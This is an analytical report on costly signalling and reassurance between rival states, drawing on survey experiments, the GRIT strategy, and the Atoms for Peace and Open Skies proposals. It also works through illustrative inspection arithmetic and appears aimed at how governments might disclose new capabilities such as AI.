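Many real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO base at about $260 million a year. The state may stop paying installments, a weakness that sunk costs don't have.

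By Kydd's standard, some of CSET's examples would reassure a rival more than others. A testing facility costs a benign and a hostile government about the same, like the flat cost of 4. Chip accounting is more promising, because a government that planned a secret training run would lose more by it than one that didn't. Interpretability research is a doubtful sign of peaceful intent, since an aggressive military would also want to understand its own systems and would recover the investment just as easily.

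Quek tested the four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and each participant read about only one kind of cost. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

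| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only if X could recover it by following through. For the other three kinds of cost, a low-cost signal was no more believable than one with no cost, perhaps because a half-hearted effort suggests that the sender is unwilling to do more. Installment costs had the weakest effect, with no statistically significant difference even between a high cost and none.

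Findings about threats may not carry over to promises. When a state spends heavily on a threat, it suggests that it is determined, which is what it wants to prove. Spending heavily on reassurance also suggests determination, but the rival needs to know what the state is determined to do.

Some preparations that look defensive can also make a threat more credible. Quek gives the example of civil defence shelters, which reduce a country's losses in a war. By the same reasoning, a government that hardened its own networks just before revealing an offensive cyber capability might seem to be getting ready to use it.

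### Small steps, announced in advance

In 1962, long before Kydd's model, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to start building trust, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). In GRIT, as described in a Macmillan psychology textbook, one side announces that it sees common interests and intends to reduce tension, then makes one or more small conciliatory gestures without waiting for an agreement. It invites the other side to respond in kind and keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. President Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear testing in 1963 is the best-known example.

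Announcing a cooperative act in advance makes it harder for a rival to overlook or explain away. If a state says what it will do and why, and then does it, the rival can check the act against the statement. Keeping each step small limits the state's loss if the rival takes advantage.

Observers can also learn more from a series of steps than from a single one. If one hostile state in three imitates each step, and its choices are independent from step to step, suspicion falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after the first step and to 0.1 after the second. But the hostile states that imitated the first step may be the patient ones, which would imitate the second as well. Suspicion would then stay at 0.25 until a step required a greater sacrifice than those states would accept, which is a reason to make the steps progressively larger.

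The psychologist Svenn Lindskold conducted many of the laboratory tests of GRIT, and his review of the research found that it broadly supported the strategy. In one such experiment, people played a repeated game for points. After the tenth trial, some received a handwritten note from the other player. One version in effect offered to cooperate if the recipient did. The other, modelled on GRIT, said that the sender would cooperate because that was how both would get the most points. Both notes led to more cooperation than no note, and the unconditional one worked better. Its advantage was greatest late in the game, when the sender was cooperating consistently and was most open to exploitation.

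Another experiment tested whether promises work better after a show of firmness. Subjects penalized the other player, who either retaliated or did not, and then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects cooperated more at first when the retaliation equaled their own penalty than when it was a different size, but the effect faded. Promises from a player who had not retaliated at all were not significantly less effective than promises from one who had retaliated equally.

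These results support announcing a step without conditions. They are weaker evidence about how large the first step should be, because players in such games risk only points. A government that misjudges a rival may lose a war, and it must also defend its concessions to critics at home.

### The assurance dilemma

GRIT was designed for two sides that want to reduce tension, but a state that discloses a capability also makes itself more intimidating. Reid Pauly studies this problem in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), an article on coercion that uses the Iranian nuclear negotiations as its case. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book on coercion, Pauly describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make its threats more severe and credible also undermine its assurance that it will not punish a target that complies.

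Cebul and colleagues recount that Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq had no guarantee against an attack whether or not it complied, because the motives for attacking it were political. Further proof of American strength could not have answered that complaint.

Cebul and colleagues, whose survey found that power weakens assurances, also tested whether a record of restraint could strengthen them. In March 2018, 1,028 Americans read about a crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

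Cebul and colleagues asked respondents to rate the credibility of China's assurances on a five-point scale. The rating was about 0.18 points lower when China, rather than the United States, had military superiority in the region, but a record of restraint raised it by about 0.34 points. That record had no detectable effect on the credibility of China's threats, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. The study found no sign that restraint helped a strong China less than a weak one.

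This is encouraging for a powerful state, with two reservations. In the scenario where China pressed Vietnam for more, it had both broken an agreement and behaved aggressively, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The respondents also had a relevant precedent to judge by, whereas a state that has just revealed a new kind of capability has no record of restraint with it. Its first visible decisions about using that capability will therefore matter a lot to whether others believe its promises.

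### Seeing the other side's view

Diplomats often hope that rivals would be less afraid if they could see a dispute from each other's perspective. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this with parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They also tested whether people fail to realise how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side.

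Respondents in both countries showed evidence of security dilemma thinking, especially the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. Someone who sees the world from a rival's position may conclude that the rival has good reason to be hostile. Abbe (2026) gives American policymakers a similar warning in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other.

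Explaining a disclosure can only do so much to reassure a rival. A government might publish a careful account of why it built a system and how the rival's own actions contributed, and a reader in the rival country could understand it perfectly yet be more worried than before. Restraint that reduces what the government can do to the rival does not depend on the rival's sympathy.

In a survey study, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that people can respond to provocation by becoming more determined, and suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation explain this. A rival that reacts this way may need a chance to save face more than proof of good intentions. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* used survey experiments in the United States and China to show that a sense of national power makes people see more threats, because they rely more on intuition. A state that has just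 displayed its strength may therefore misjudge whether its rival is answering a conciliatory step in good faith, and GRIT depends on that judgment.

### From students and voters to leaders

Almost all of this evidence comes from people with no experience leading foreign policy. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Leaders and voters do hold different views, but much of that gap comes from basic differences in who they are, and less from leaders' expertise.

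Costly signals in particular seem to affect politicians. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon describe an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both tied hands and sunk costs influenced how determined the members thought a country was, as they did with the public. How much a signal convinced a member depended on the member's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. A disclosure that reassures one government could therefore fail to reassure its successor.

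Leaders also decide with advisers. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues compared groups with individuals and found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve and changed it less when new information arrived. If groups are equally slow to revise their views of an adversary's hostility, reassurance that comes weeks after a disclosure may be too late, which would favour presenting the two together.

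The direction of these effects is more likely to hold outside the experiments than their size. Yoder and Haynes think that policymakers may be more rational than students, which would make reassurance succeed more often than it did in their laboratory. Cebul and colleagues got similar results from the respondents who most resembled policymakers. But no experiment reproduces the fear of losing a country, or the intelligence agencies and rival factions that interpret a signal before a leader hears of it.

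### Restraint from a position of strength

Critics of reassurance worry that a rival will exploit restraint. In Kydd's model, a benign state that cooperates with a hostile one does lose α in the first round, but it can keep that loss small, and it learns that its rival is hostile before it risks more. GRIT also protects the sender by leaving its means of retaliation intact. In the survey of Americans, a record of restraint did not weaken China's threats, which counts against the idea that restraint makes a state look soft, at least to those respondents.

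A related objection is that a strong country should not make concessions to adversaries at all. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reply that restraint would benefit the United States itself by making a preventive war less likely. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. Their argument holds only if the rival might really attack or race, because otherwise the United States gains nothing from restraint.

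Although strength makes a state's assurances harder to believe, it can make its concessions more informative. Suppose a weak state accepts the limit from the first example. It loses 2 whether it is benign or hostile, because it could not have gained from the forbidden uses. Both types accept, so the rival can attribute the concession to weakness. A strong hostile state would lose 8 by accepting the same limit, so the rival learns much more when a strong state accepts it.

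Cebul and colleagues offer Otto von Bismarck as an example. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor refrained from annexing Austrian territory and bound Germany by treaty to show that it wanted no further changes. Nobody could have thought that Germany held back out of weakness. Cebul and colleagues credit these policies with delaying a Franco-Russian alliance for decades, until Bismarck's successors undid his work. Germany's neighbours were right to be reassured by Bismarck, but his restraint did not show how the next government would behave.

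A strong state can also make gestures that look generous but sacrifice little, such as retiring a system it has already replaced. To be believable, a concession has to give up something that a hostile state in its position would want to use. Making such a concession becomes difficult if the state expects an advantage so large that, as Patell and Guest warn, an aggressor would accept almost any loss now to exploit it later.

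## What did Atoms for Peace reveal, offer and achieve?

In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower described the American nuclear arsenal and proposed sharing nuclear material for civilian use. The speech is one of the better documented attempts to pair disclosure with reassurance, because declassified records show what American officials wanted from it and how Moscow responded.

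### The precedent of 1946

The United States had once before displayed its strength while offering restraint. Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy on 14 June 1946, according to *Disarmament Negotiations*, an official American chronology archived by the human rights group ICAAD. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

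On 1 July, the American military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific while Soviet observers watched. It exploded another under water on 25 July. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the first test had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament.

The military ran the tests to learn what the bomb did to ships, and nobody designed the Baruch Plan to offset the alarm, so the two were not a pairing. The tests were also not the only reason the plan failed. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb and wanted the weapons banned before any system of control was set up. Some on the Soviet side thought their position was weak. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained in October 1946 that his country seemed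 to oppose the whole idea of verification.

### From candour to an offer

In January 1953 a panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the State Department a new reason for disclosure. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the panel's thinking to NSC 68, an American strategy paper of 1950. NSC 68 assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only when it could destroy 100 American cities. American intelligence expected half of the Soviet bombs to miss, so the Soviet Union would need 200, which it might have by mid-1954.

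Oppenheimer's panel was less sure of the number, and thought a "knockout blow" might take as few as 600 bombs or as many as 15,000, depending largely on air defences. Neither government could know when the other would reach that point, and the panel feared that one of them might start a preventive war because of a bad estimate. It therefore advised the next president to tell the American public and the Soviet Union more about the American arsenal. The aim was to prevent a miscalculation, which is different from deterrence.

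Eisenhower's staff responded with Operation Candor. A press report in the CIA's *Operation Candor* (1953) describes plans for a series of speeches by the president, the Cabinet and others on the problems the government faced, from atomic weapons to taxes. C. D. Jackson, the president's adviser on psychological warfare, led the work. He and others found the drafts on nuclear danger too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them.

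In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a weapon about 20 times as powerful as its first bomb. That month Eisenhower thought of a bank of nuclear fuel to which the United States and the Soviet Union would both contribute. The disclosure had been a separate project for months, and pairing it with this offer made it possible to deliver.

### What the speech disclosed

In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), Eisenhower said that the United States had conducted 42 test explosions since its first in July 1945. Its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first, and its hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT. The stockpile exceeded "by many times" the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. A single air group could carry more explosive power than all the bombs that had fallen on Britain in that war. All four armed services could use atomic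 weapons.

Eisenhower did not say how many bombs the United States had, how fast it was making them or where it kept them. His comparison with the Second World War could have described very different arsenals, though it sounded precise. The Eisenhower Library puts the American hydrogen test of November 1952 at 10 megatons, so a handful of weapons that size could have made the comparison true. American officials considered telling their allies much more. A proposal published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* would have given NATO countries the approximate number of weapons in each range of yields.

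Eisenhower was more forthcoming about American weakness. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union had tested a device involving thermonuclear reactions, and that a surprise attack could do "hideous damage" despite any defence or superiority in numbers. He also plainly threatened retaliation, saying an attacker's land "would be laid waste", but immediately added that this did not express the true purpose and hopes of the United States.

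### An offer that suited the stronger side

Eisenhower proposed that the main nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material (the material that can sustain a nuclear explosion) from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store it safely and allocate it to medicine, farming and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. The first contributions would be small, and private talks would settle how much each country gave. The plan could start without a worldwide system of inspection, which had been a sticking point since 1946. (Eisenhower returned to inspection two years later with Open Skies.)

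Eisenhower's staff called the idea "Baruch by the backdoor". The United States had far more fissile material than the Soviet Union, so it could contribute to the proposed bank of fissile material and keep its lead, while an equal contribution would take a much larger share of the Soviet stock. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* adds that refusing would badly damage the Soviet Union politically, since poorer countries would like the plan.

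Suppose the United States has enough material for 1,000 bombs, and the Soviet Union has enough for 100 and produces enough for 50 more each year. The Soviet Union would then reach NSC 68's figure of 200 in two years. If each country gave the bank enough material for 25 bombs a year, the Soviet Union would need four years, and the United States would give up only 2.5% of its present stock annually. But if each gave 10% of its stock, the United States would contribute enough for 100 bombs and the Soviet Union enough for 10, and the American lead would stay at ten to one. The plan's effect therefore depended on the ratio of the two countries' contributions, which the speech left to private talks.

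Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, saw a flaw in the plan. Hydrogen bombs need much less fissile material for the same explosive force. If they cut the requirement in the example by three quarters, the Soviet Union would need only 50 bombs' worth of material, which it would already have. Strauss (1953), in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, also warned that the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks and production for such an agreement to be practical yet. Without that knowledge, it could not tell how much a contribution had weakened the Soviet Union.

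The offer was also a poor signal of American intentions because the United States would give up so little. An American government that planned to use its superiority for coercion could have given up the same small share and kept that superiority. Both a benign and a hostile United States had reason to make the offer (a pooling outcome), so the Soviet Union could learn little from it.

### How Moscow answered

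The American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about the speech a day in advance and asked him to pay attention to its proposals. *Pravda* then printed an 800-word summary that the CIA's *World Reaction to President Eisenhower's UN Address* (1953) judged essentially fair, except that it left out every reference to American atomic strength. Radio Moscow's commentators instead emphasized those references in broadcasts that were not directed at Soviet listeners. One said that Eisenhower "actually came out with a threat of atomic warfare". Eisenhower could not prevent Soviet media from separating the disclosure from the reassurance he had paired with it.

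Yugoslavia's foreign minister, Koča Popović, predicted that the Soviet Union would refuse to take part if it was far behind, because taking part would reveal the gap. The first official Soviet reply came on 21 December. According to Bohlen's reading of it, summarised in the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953), Moscow agreed to talk but objected that the contributions would be small and that the plan would not limit the use of atomic weapons. At a conference in Berlin early the next year, Molotov gave Dulles a draft declaration that would have committed both countries not to use atomic weapons.

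While diplomats worked on the details, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. On 19 March Washington sent Moscow a memorandum on how the new agency would work. Two weeks later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests.

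The Soviet government rejected the plan in a note of 27 April, which the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954) reproduces. The note made three main arguments:

- Countries would give up a small part of their material and make bombs with the rest. Production was rising so fast that the contributions would not reduce the number of new weapons.
- Civilian reactors produce material for bombs while they generate electricity, so spreading them without controls would intensify the arms race.
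- The plan put no limit on using the weapons, even though people in many countries were increasingly uneasy about the hydrogen bomb.

American evidence supports the first two arguments. In a mid-1950s draft paper held by the National Security Archive, an American official estimated that the world's power reactors would need about 1,000 kg of nuclear material a year by the end of the decade. That was not a substantial part of presumed American output. The official thought the programme's main danger was the spread of reactors and plutonium separation. Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* (Bowie, 1953) that a complete plan must control the production, custody and use of atomic materials. The fuel bank did not meet that standard, because it would have taken custody of only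 a fraction of the materials.

The Soviet Union, like the United States, offered a form of restraint that would have hurt its rival more than itself. The Soviet counter-offer, a promise not to use atomic weapons, would have weakened the American advantage and left the large Soviet army in Europe untouched. The CIA thought Moscow wanted to make it politically difficult for the United States to use nuclear weapons except in retaliation.

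On 1 May 1954 Dulles told Molotov in a written reply that the proposed agency was not meant to control atomic weapons. This helped the proposal survive, but it gave up the part of the offer that might have reassured the Soviet Union about the American arsenal.

### Sincerity, propaganda and cover

Some of Eisenhower's private writing supports the view that he sincerely wanted arms control. In a memorandum to Jackson on 31 December 1953, archived as *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, he worried that nuclear weapons favoured a country willing to launch a surprise attack, and he warned that the American lead alone should not determine policy. But he also asked what would happen to the American position if atomic weapons disappeared, and he thought the Soviet Union would never accept the inspection that total disarmament required.

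The evidence that Atoms for Peace served as propaganda is equally good. A specialist in psychological warfare ran the project, and in February 1954 officials drew up a plan to promote the proposal at home and abroad (Eisenhower Foundation, *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, 1954). The government's radio station, Voice of America, gave the subject more attention than any other. American officials valued Atoms for Peace partly for countering foreign protests against American bomb tests.

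That last use comes close to the third reading, that the speech was cover for a build-up. A newsletter from FAS, an association of American scientists, reported the planned talks on the pool alongside news that the United States was relying more on atomic weapons. The timing does not prove that the speech was a cover, because President Truman had approved much of the expansion in weapons production before Eisenhower took office. The programme did, however, later help the United States defend its tests.

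The three readings are compatible. Eisenhower seems to have wanted to lower the risk of surprise attack on terms that preserved the American lead, and to have been willing to settle for a propaganda victory if Moscow refused. An offer made only for effect would hardly have needed three more years of negotiation. But the terms mattered more to the Soviet Union than Eisenhower's sincerity, because they would have left it further behind.

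### The race went on

The speech did not slow the arms race. The United States had 1,169 warheads in 1953, 5,543 in 1957 and 18,638 in 1960, according to declassified figures. Outside estimates of the Soviet arsenal, which are less certain, rise from about 120 warheads in 1953 to about 650 in 1957 and 1,600 in 1960. The Soviet Union passed NSC 68's figure of 200 warheads around 1955 but did not attack.

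There is little sign that the disclosure sped up the race either. The Soviet Union had tested its more powerful weapon four months before the speech, both countries were already expanding production, and Soviet scientists could learn more from the American tests than from Eisenhower's comparisons. He revealed too little, too late in the race, for the case to show much about how a rival reacts to real news of a capability.

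In 1956 the United States also proposed that it and the Soviet Union stop making fissile material for weapons. Burr (2010) calls Eisenhower the first president to seek such a cutoff. A cutoff would have limited future arsenals more than the fuel bank would, but it too favoured the country with the larger stock. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* recounts that Eisenhower noted a cutoff would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability". The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his country should accept one when the Americans had been producing fissile material for five years longer.

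### The agency that survived

Atoms for Peace was much more successful at building an institution. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that Moscow eventually joined the negotiations because it saw openings for political influence and scientific collaboration, and because it did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy around the world. The offer gave the Soviet Union something to lose by staying out, even though it had not persuaded Moscow that American intentions were peaceful.

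An international conference unanimously approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency began work in 1957. By then it bore little resemblance to the original plan. Fischer, in *Looking back*, recalls that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency. The most important was to reduce American and Soviet nuclear stocks until neither side could deliver a knockout blow. When the agency started, none of the four tasks was likely to be carried out soon.

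The agency's power to check on civilian programmes was also limited. The American negotiator, James Wadsworth, wanted countries that received help with power reactors to hand over their spent fuel, which contains plutonium, for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and others objected, and Washington told him to give way. Eisenhower did not want to endanger the agency and doubted that nuclear power would be economical for at least a decade. According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, his administration also gave way because it worried mainly about the size of the Soviet arsenal, and a few bombs' worth of plutonium missing elsewhere made little difference to that.

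The planned *safeguards* were accounting and inspections meant to reveal any diversion of civilian material to weapons. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 showed that they would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened. Even strict inspections could leave as much as 10% of nuclear fuel production unaccounted for. The agency became far more important after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors a central role. The agency's founders had not foreseen this, and regarded safeguards as a stopgap until a disarmament agreement.

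### Reactors and the spread of the bomb

Civilian aid spread much faster than the means of checking it. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. Between 1954 and 1956 he set aside 40,200 kg of fissile material for reactors at home and abroad, according to an official summary in ICAAD's archive. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, the United States exhibited a small reactor, and France went further by sharing what it knew about extracting plutonium from spent fuel. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* argues that this exchange of knowledge later helped nine would-be nuclear powers, among them India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

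India is the clearest case of peaceful nuclear aid helping a country build a nuclear explosive. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in 1960 with American heavy water. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but did not have to admit international inspectors. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant and used it in a nuclear test in May 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. Atoms for Peace was only partly responsible, because CIRUS was mainly Canadian aid. The case is also better evidence about aid without safeguards than about aid that inspectors could check.

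Matthew Fuhrmann's broader study, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), supports the same conclusion. It analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Some governments may have sought civilian help because they already wanted the option of a bomb, which would make the aid look more harmful than it was.

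Withholding American help would not have kept the knowledge secret for long. Eisenhower said in the speech that other nations, "possibly all others", would eventually share it, and Canada, France and the Soviet Union were all potential suppliers. Providing aid gave Washington a chance to attach conditions, and the IAEA later took over the safeguards in many of the United States' bilateral agreements. For the first two decades, however, Atoms for Peace probably did more to spread the ability to make weapons than to limit it. The Soviet Union had pointed out the basic problem in its note of April 1954, and Washington went ahead before it had a solution.

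## Why did the Soviet Union reject Open Skies?

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). Each country would also provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air and take home as many pictures as it liked.

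Atoms for Peace had paired a disclosure with an offer, but Eisenhower intended the disclosure in Open Skies to be reassuring in itself. If Soviet planes could photograph every American airfield, the United States could hardly prepare a surprise attack without the Soviets noticing. He wanted inspection to come before disarmament because nobody had found a way to verify that a country had given up all its nuclear weapons.

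### What American officials expected to gain

The idea for Open Skies came from a panel that met in June 1955 at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, to look for Soviet vulnerabilities. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, sponsored the panel, and the economist Walt Rostow chaired it. The notes to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* trace the proposal to the panel's report, which called for "free overflights of aircraft" and mutual inspection of military installations.

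In an internal memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, Corso (1955) complained that the panel's unrealistic proposals mostly cancelled out its good suggestions. On 12 July Secretary of State Dulles told Rockefeller that he gravely doubted whether the president should get such advice from outside the State Department (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation*, 1955).

Dulles had come to support the aerial inspection plan by 20 July, when he drafted the secret *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*. In it, he reported that military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". He also hoped that a spectacular offer would deprive Moscow of the propaganda advantage of its slogan "ban the bomb". A few congressional leaders could know in advance, but nobody was to hint that the offer was premeditated.

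Eisenhower already had an alternative in the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above Soviet defences, which he had authorised in November 1954. An internal CIA history of the aircraft (1992) says he hoped the Soviet Union would accept Open Skies, because secret flights might start a war. But it also quotes him as saying that he would give the proposal "one shot" and fly the U-2 if the Soviets refused.

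Other evidence suggests that the offer was more than a stunt. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that, a week after the speech, Dulles wanted to send Moscow a detailed note and to avoid criticising it for at least a month. Eisenhower was willing to accept some Soviet inspection proposals in return. Rostow later wrote a history of the episode, and his publisher describes the episode as a "stunning, if transient" psychological and political victory for the United States.

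Like Atoms for Peace, the offer by itself revealed little about American intentions, since the United States stood to gain photographs if Moscow accepted and a propaganda victory if it refused. Carrying it out would have revealed more, because a United States planning a surprise attack would have lost much of its chance of surprise once Soviet planes could fly overhead. But the offer could reassure Khrushchev in this way only if he thought the Americans expected him to accept it.

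### Khrushchev's answer

Premier Nikolai Bulganin, chairing the session, responded politely. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, was "100 percent negative", as Bohlen (1955) noted in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet*. Khrushchev said that the plan would only help both intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and that it would leave armaments as they were or even let them grow. He told Eisenhower that he believed in the president's sincerity, but the next day he told a group that people at conferences always made proposals they knew the other side would reject.

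Eisenhower suggested to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and his wartime ally, that Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. The example was unfortunate because it reminded the Soviet leaders how useful the photographs would be to an attacker.

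American intelligence agencies saw the plan as a source of intelligence. *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), a file of Intelligence Advisory Committee papers, shows a task force asking for lists of the targets that inspectors should watch for signs of surprise attack. The task force also noted that inspection might expand to cover "essential information on Soviet developments and capabilities". Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had groups working on steel, industry, government budgets and the armed services. Khrushchev had therefore described the plan accurately, though none of this proves bad faith, because warning of an attack is a kind of intelligence.

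Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) traces how the public Soviet objections changed over the next year. In August 1955 Bulganin objected that both countries were large enough to hide anything and that the plan left out bases in other countries. The United States then extended the offer to overseas bases. In November Molotov offered to consider aerial photography in the "final stage" of disarmament, a stage neither government expected to reach. By the winter Soviet officials were calling the plan a menace that would give the US Air Force "target identification".

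The Soviet Union had its own plan against surprise attack, which called for inspection posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for armies assembling. Eisenhower thought this showed that the Soviets were preoccupied with land warfare. The posts might have given warning of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but bombers could have struck before any army moved. The United States eventually added the posts to its own proposal.

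American publicity for Open Skies weakened the US bargaining position, because the president had staked his prestige on aerial inspection and the Soviet Union could demand large concessions in return. In 1952 the United States had proposed limiting American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 and 1.5 million each. The Soviet Union accepted in May 1955, but the United States no longer wanted to cut so far and set the proposal aside. Britain and France disliked an American position that looked like inspection without disarmament. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to the American and Soviet inspection plans and to whatever disarmament was already feasible.

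In March 1956 the United States suggested a trial over a strip of land 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country, but Moscow refused that too. Soviet leaders may have seen even a small first step, of the kind GRIT recommends, as a precedent for photographing the rest of the country.

### Equal terms, unequal effects

Open Skies would have given both countries the same rights, but the Soviet Union had much more secrecy to lose. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* estimated that anybody could photograph 99% of American territory by hiring a private plane, and assumed that the Soviets had already done so. The United States had few pictures of the Soviet interior, because its reconnaissance planes could not fly far past the border and its camera balloons drifted with the wind.

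Accepting Open Skies would have revealed where Soviet forces were, which an attacker needs to know, and how weak they were. In *Open Skies*, a history of the idea, Jones (2014) describes the concern about revealing weakness as the main motive for the refusal. American officials at the time saw the refusal as evidence of sinister intent, so they may have mistaken Soviet fear for aggression.

In 1955 the Soviet Union looked stronger than it was. Western observers at an air show that year reported more than 30 of the new long-range Bison bombers. According to the CIA history, they had seen the same ten aircraft, which circled out of sight and flew past again. Aerial inspection would have exposed this bluff and made the Soviet Union look less able to retaliate.

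Fear of exposure was probably not the only reason the Soviet Union refused. The State Department's historians connect the refusal with a settled Soviet policy of rejecting all international inspection. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* suggests that Moscow also wanted to hide its forced-labour camps. But the habit of secrecy is hard to separate from the fear of exposure, because the Soviet Union had been the weaker nuclear power for as long as it had discussed inspection with the United States.

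### How much inspection is too much?

Coe and Vaynman (2020) build a general theory around this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two states could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is monitoring. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection would show each state that its rival is complying, without revealing so much that the rival's security suffers.

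A hypothetical example shows how this can fail. Suppose that each American flight photographs a random tenth of the Soviet Union, and that analysts find every base in the pictures. After n flights, the chance of having found a given forbidden secret base is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The Soviet Union also has 20 permitted bomber bases whose locations the United States does not know, and the flights have the same chance of revealing each of them.

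| Flights | Chance of finding a forbidden base | Permitted bases still hidden, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 7.0 |
| 13 | 75% | 5.1 |
| 16 | 81% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 88% | 2.4 |

If the United States wants at least an 80% chance of catching a violation, it needs at least 16 flights. If the Soviet Union thinks it needs five hidden bases to be able to strike back after an attack, it can allow at most 13 flights. No number of flights suits both, even if neither state wants a war and the Soviet Union has no plans to cheat.

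The outcome depends on how strong the inspected state is. With 40 bases instead of 20, the Soviet Union could allow up to 19 flights, so any number from 16 to 19 would work. The United States could accept any number of Soviet flights over its own bases if the Soviets already knew where those bases were. A deal would also become possible if the United States settled for a 70% chance of catching a violation, since it would then need only 12 flights.

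Real inspectors choose what to photograph, and bombers can move after the plane has gone. Such movement makes agreement easier because it reduces a photograph's value to an attacker more than its value as evidence that a base exists. But monitoring can also reveal capabilities or targets outside the agreement, as the Belfer Center's seminar summary *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* points out.

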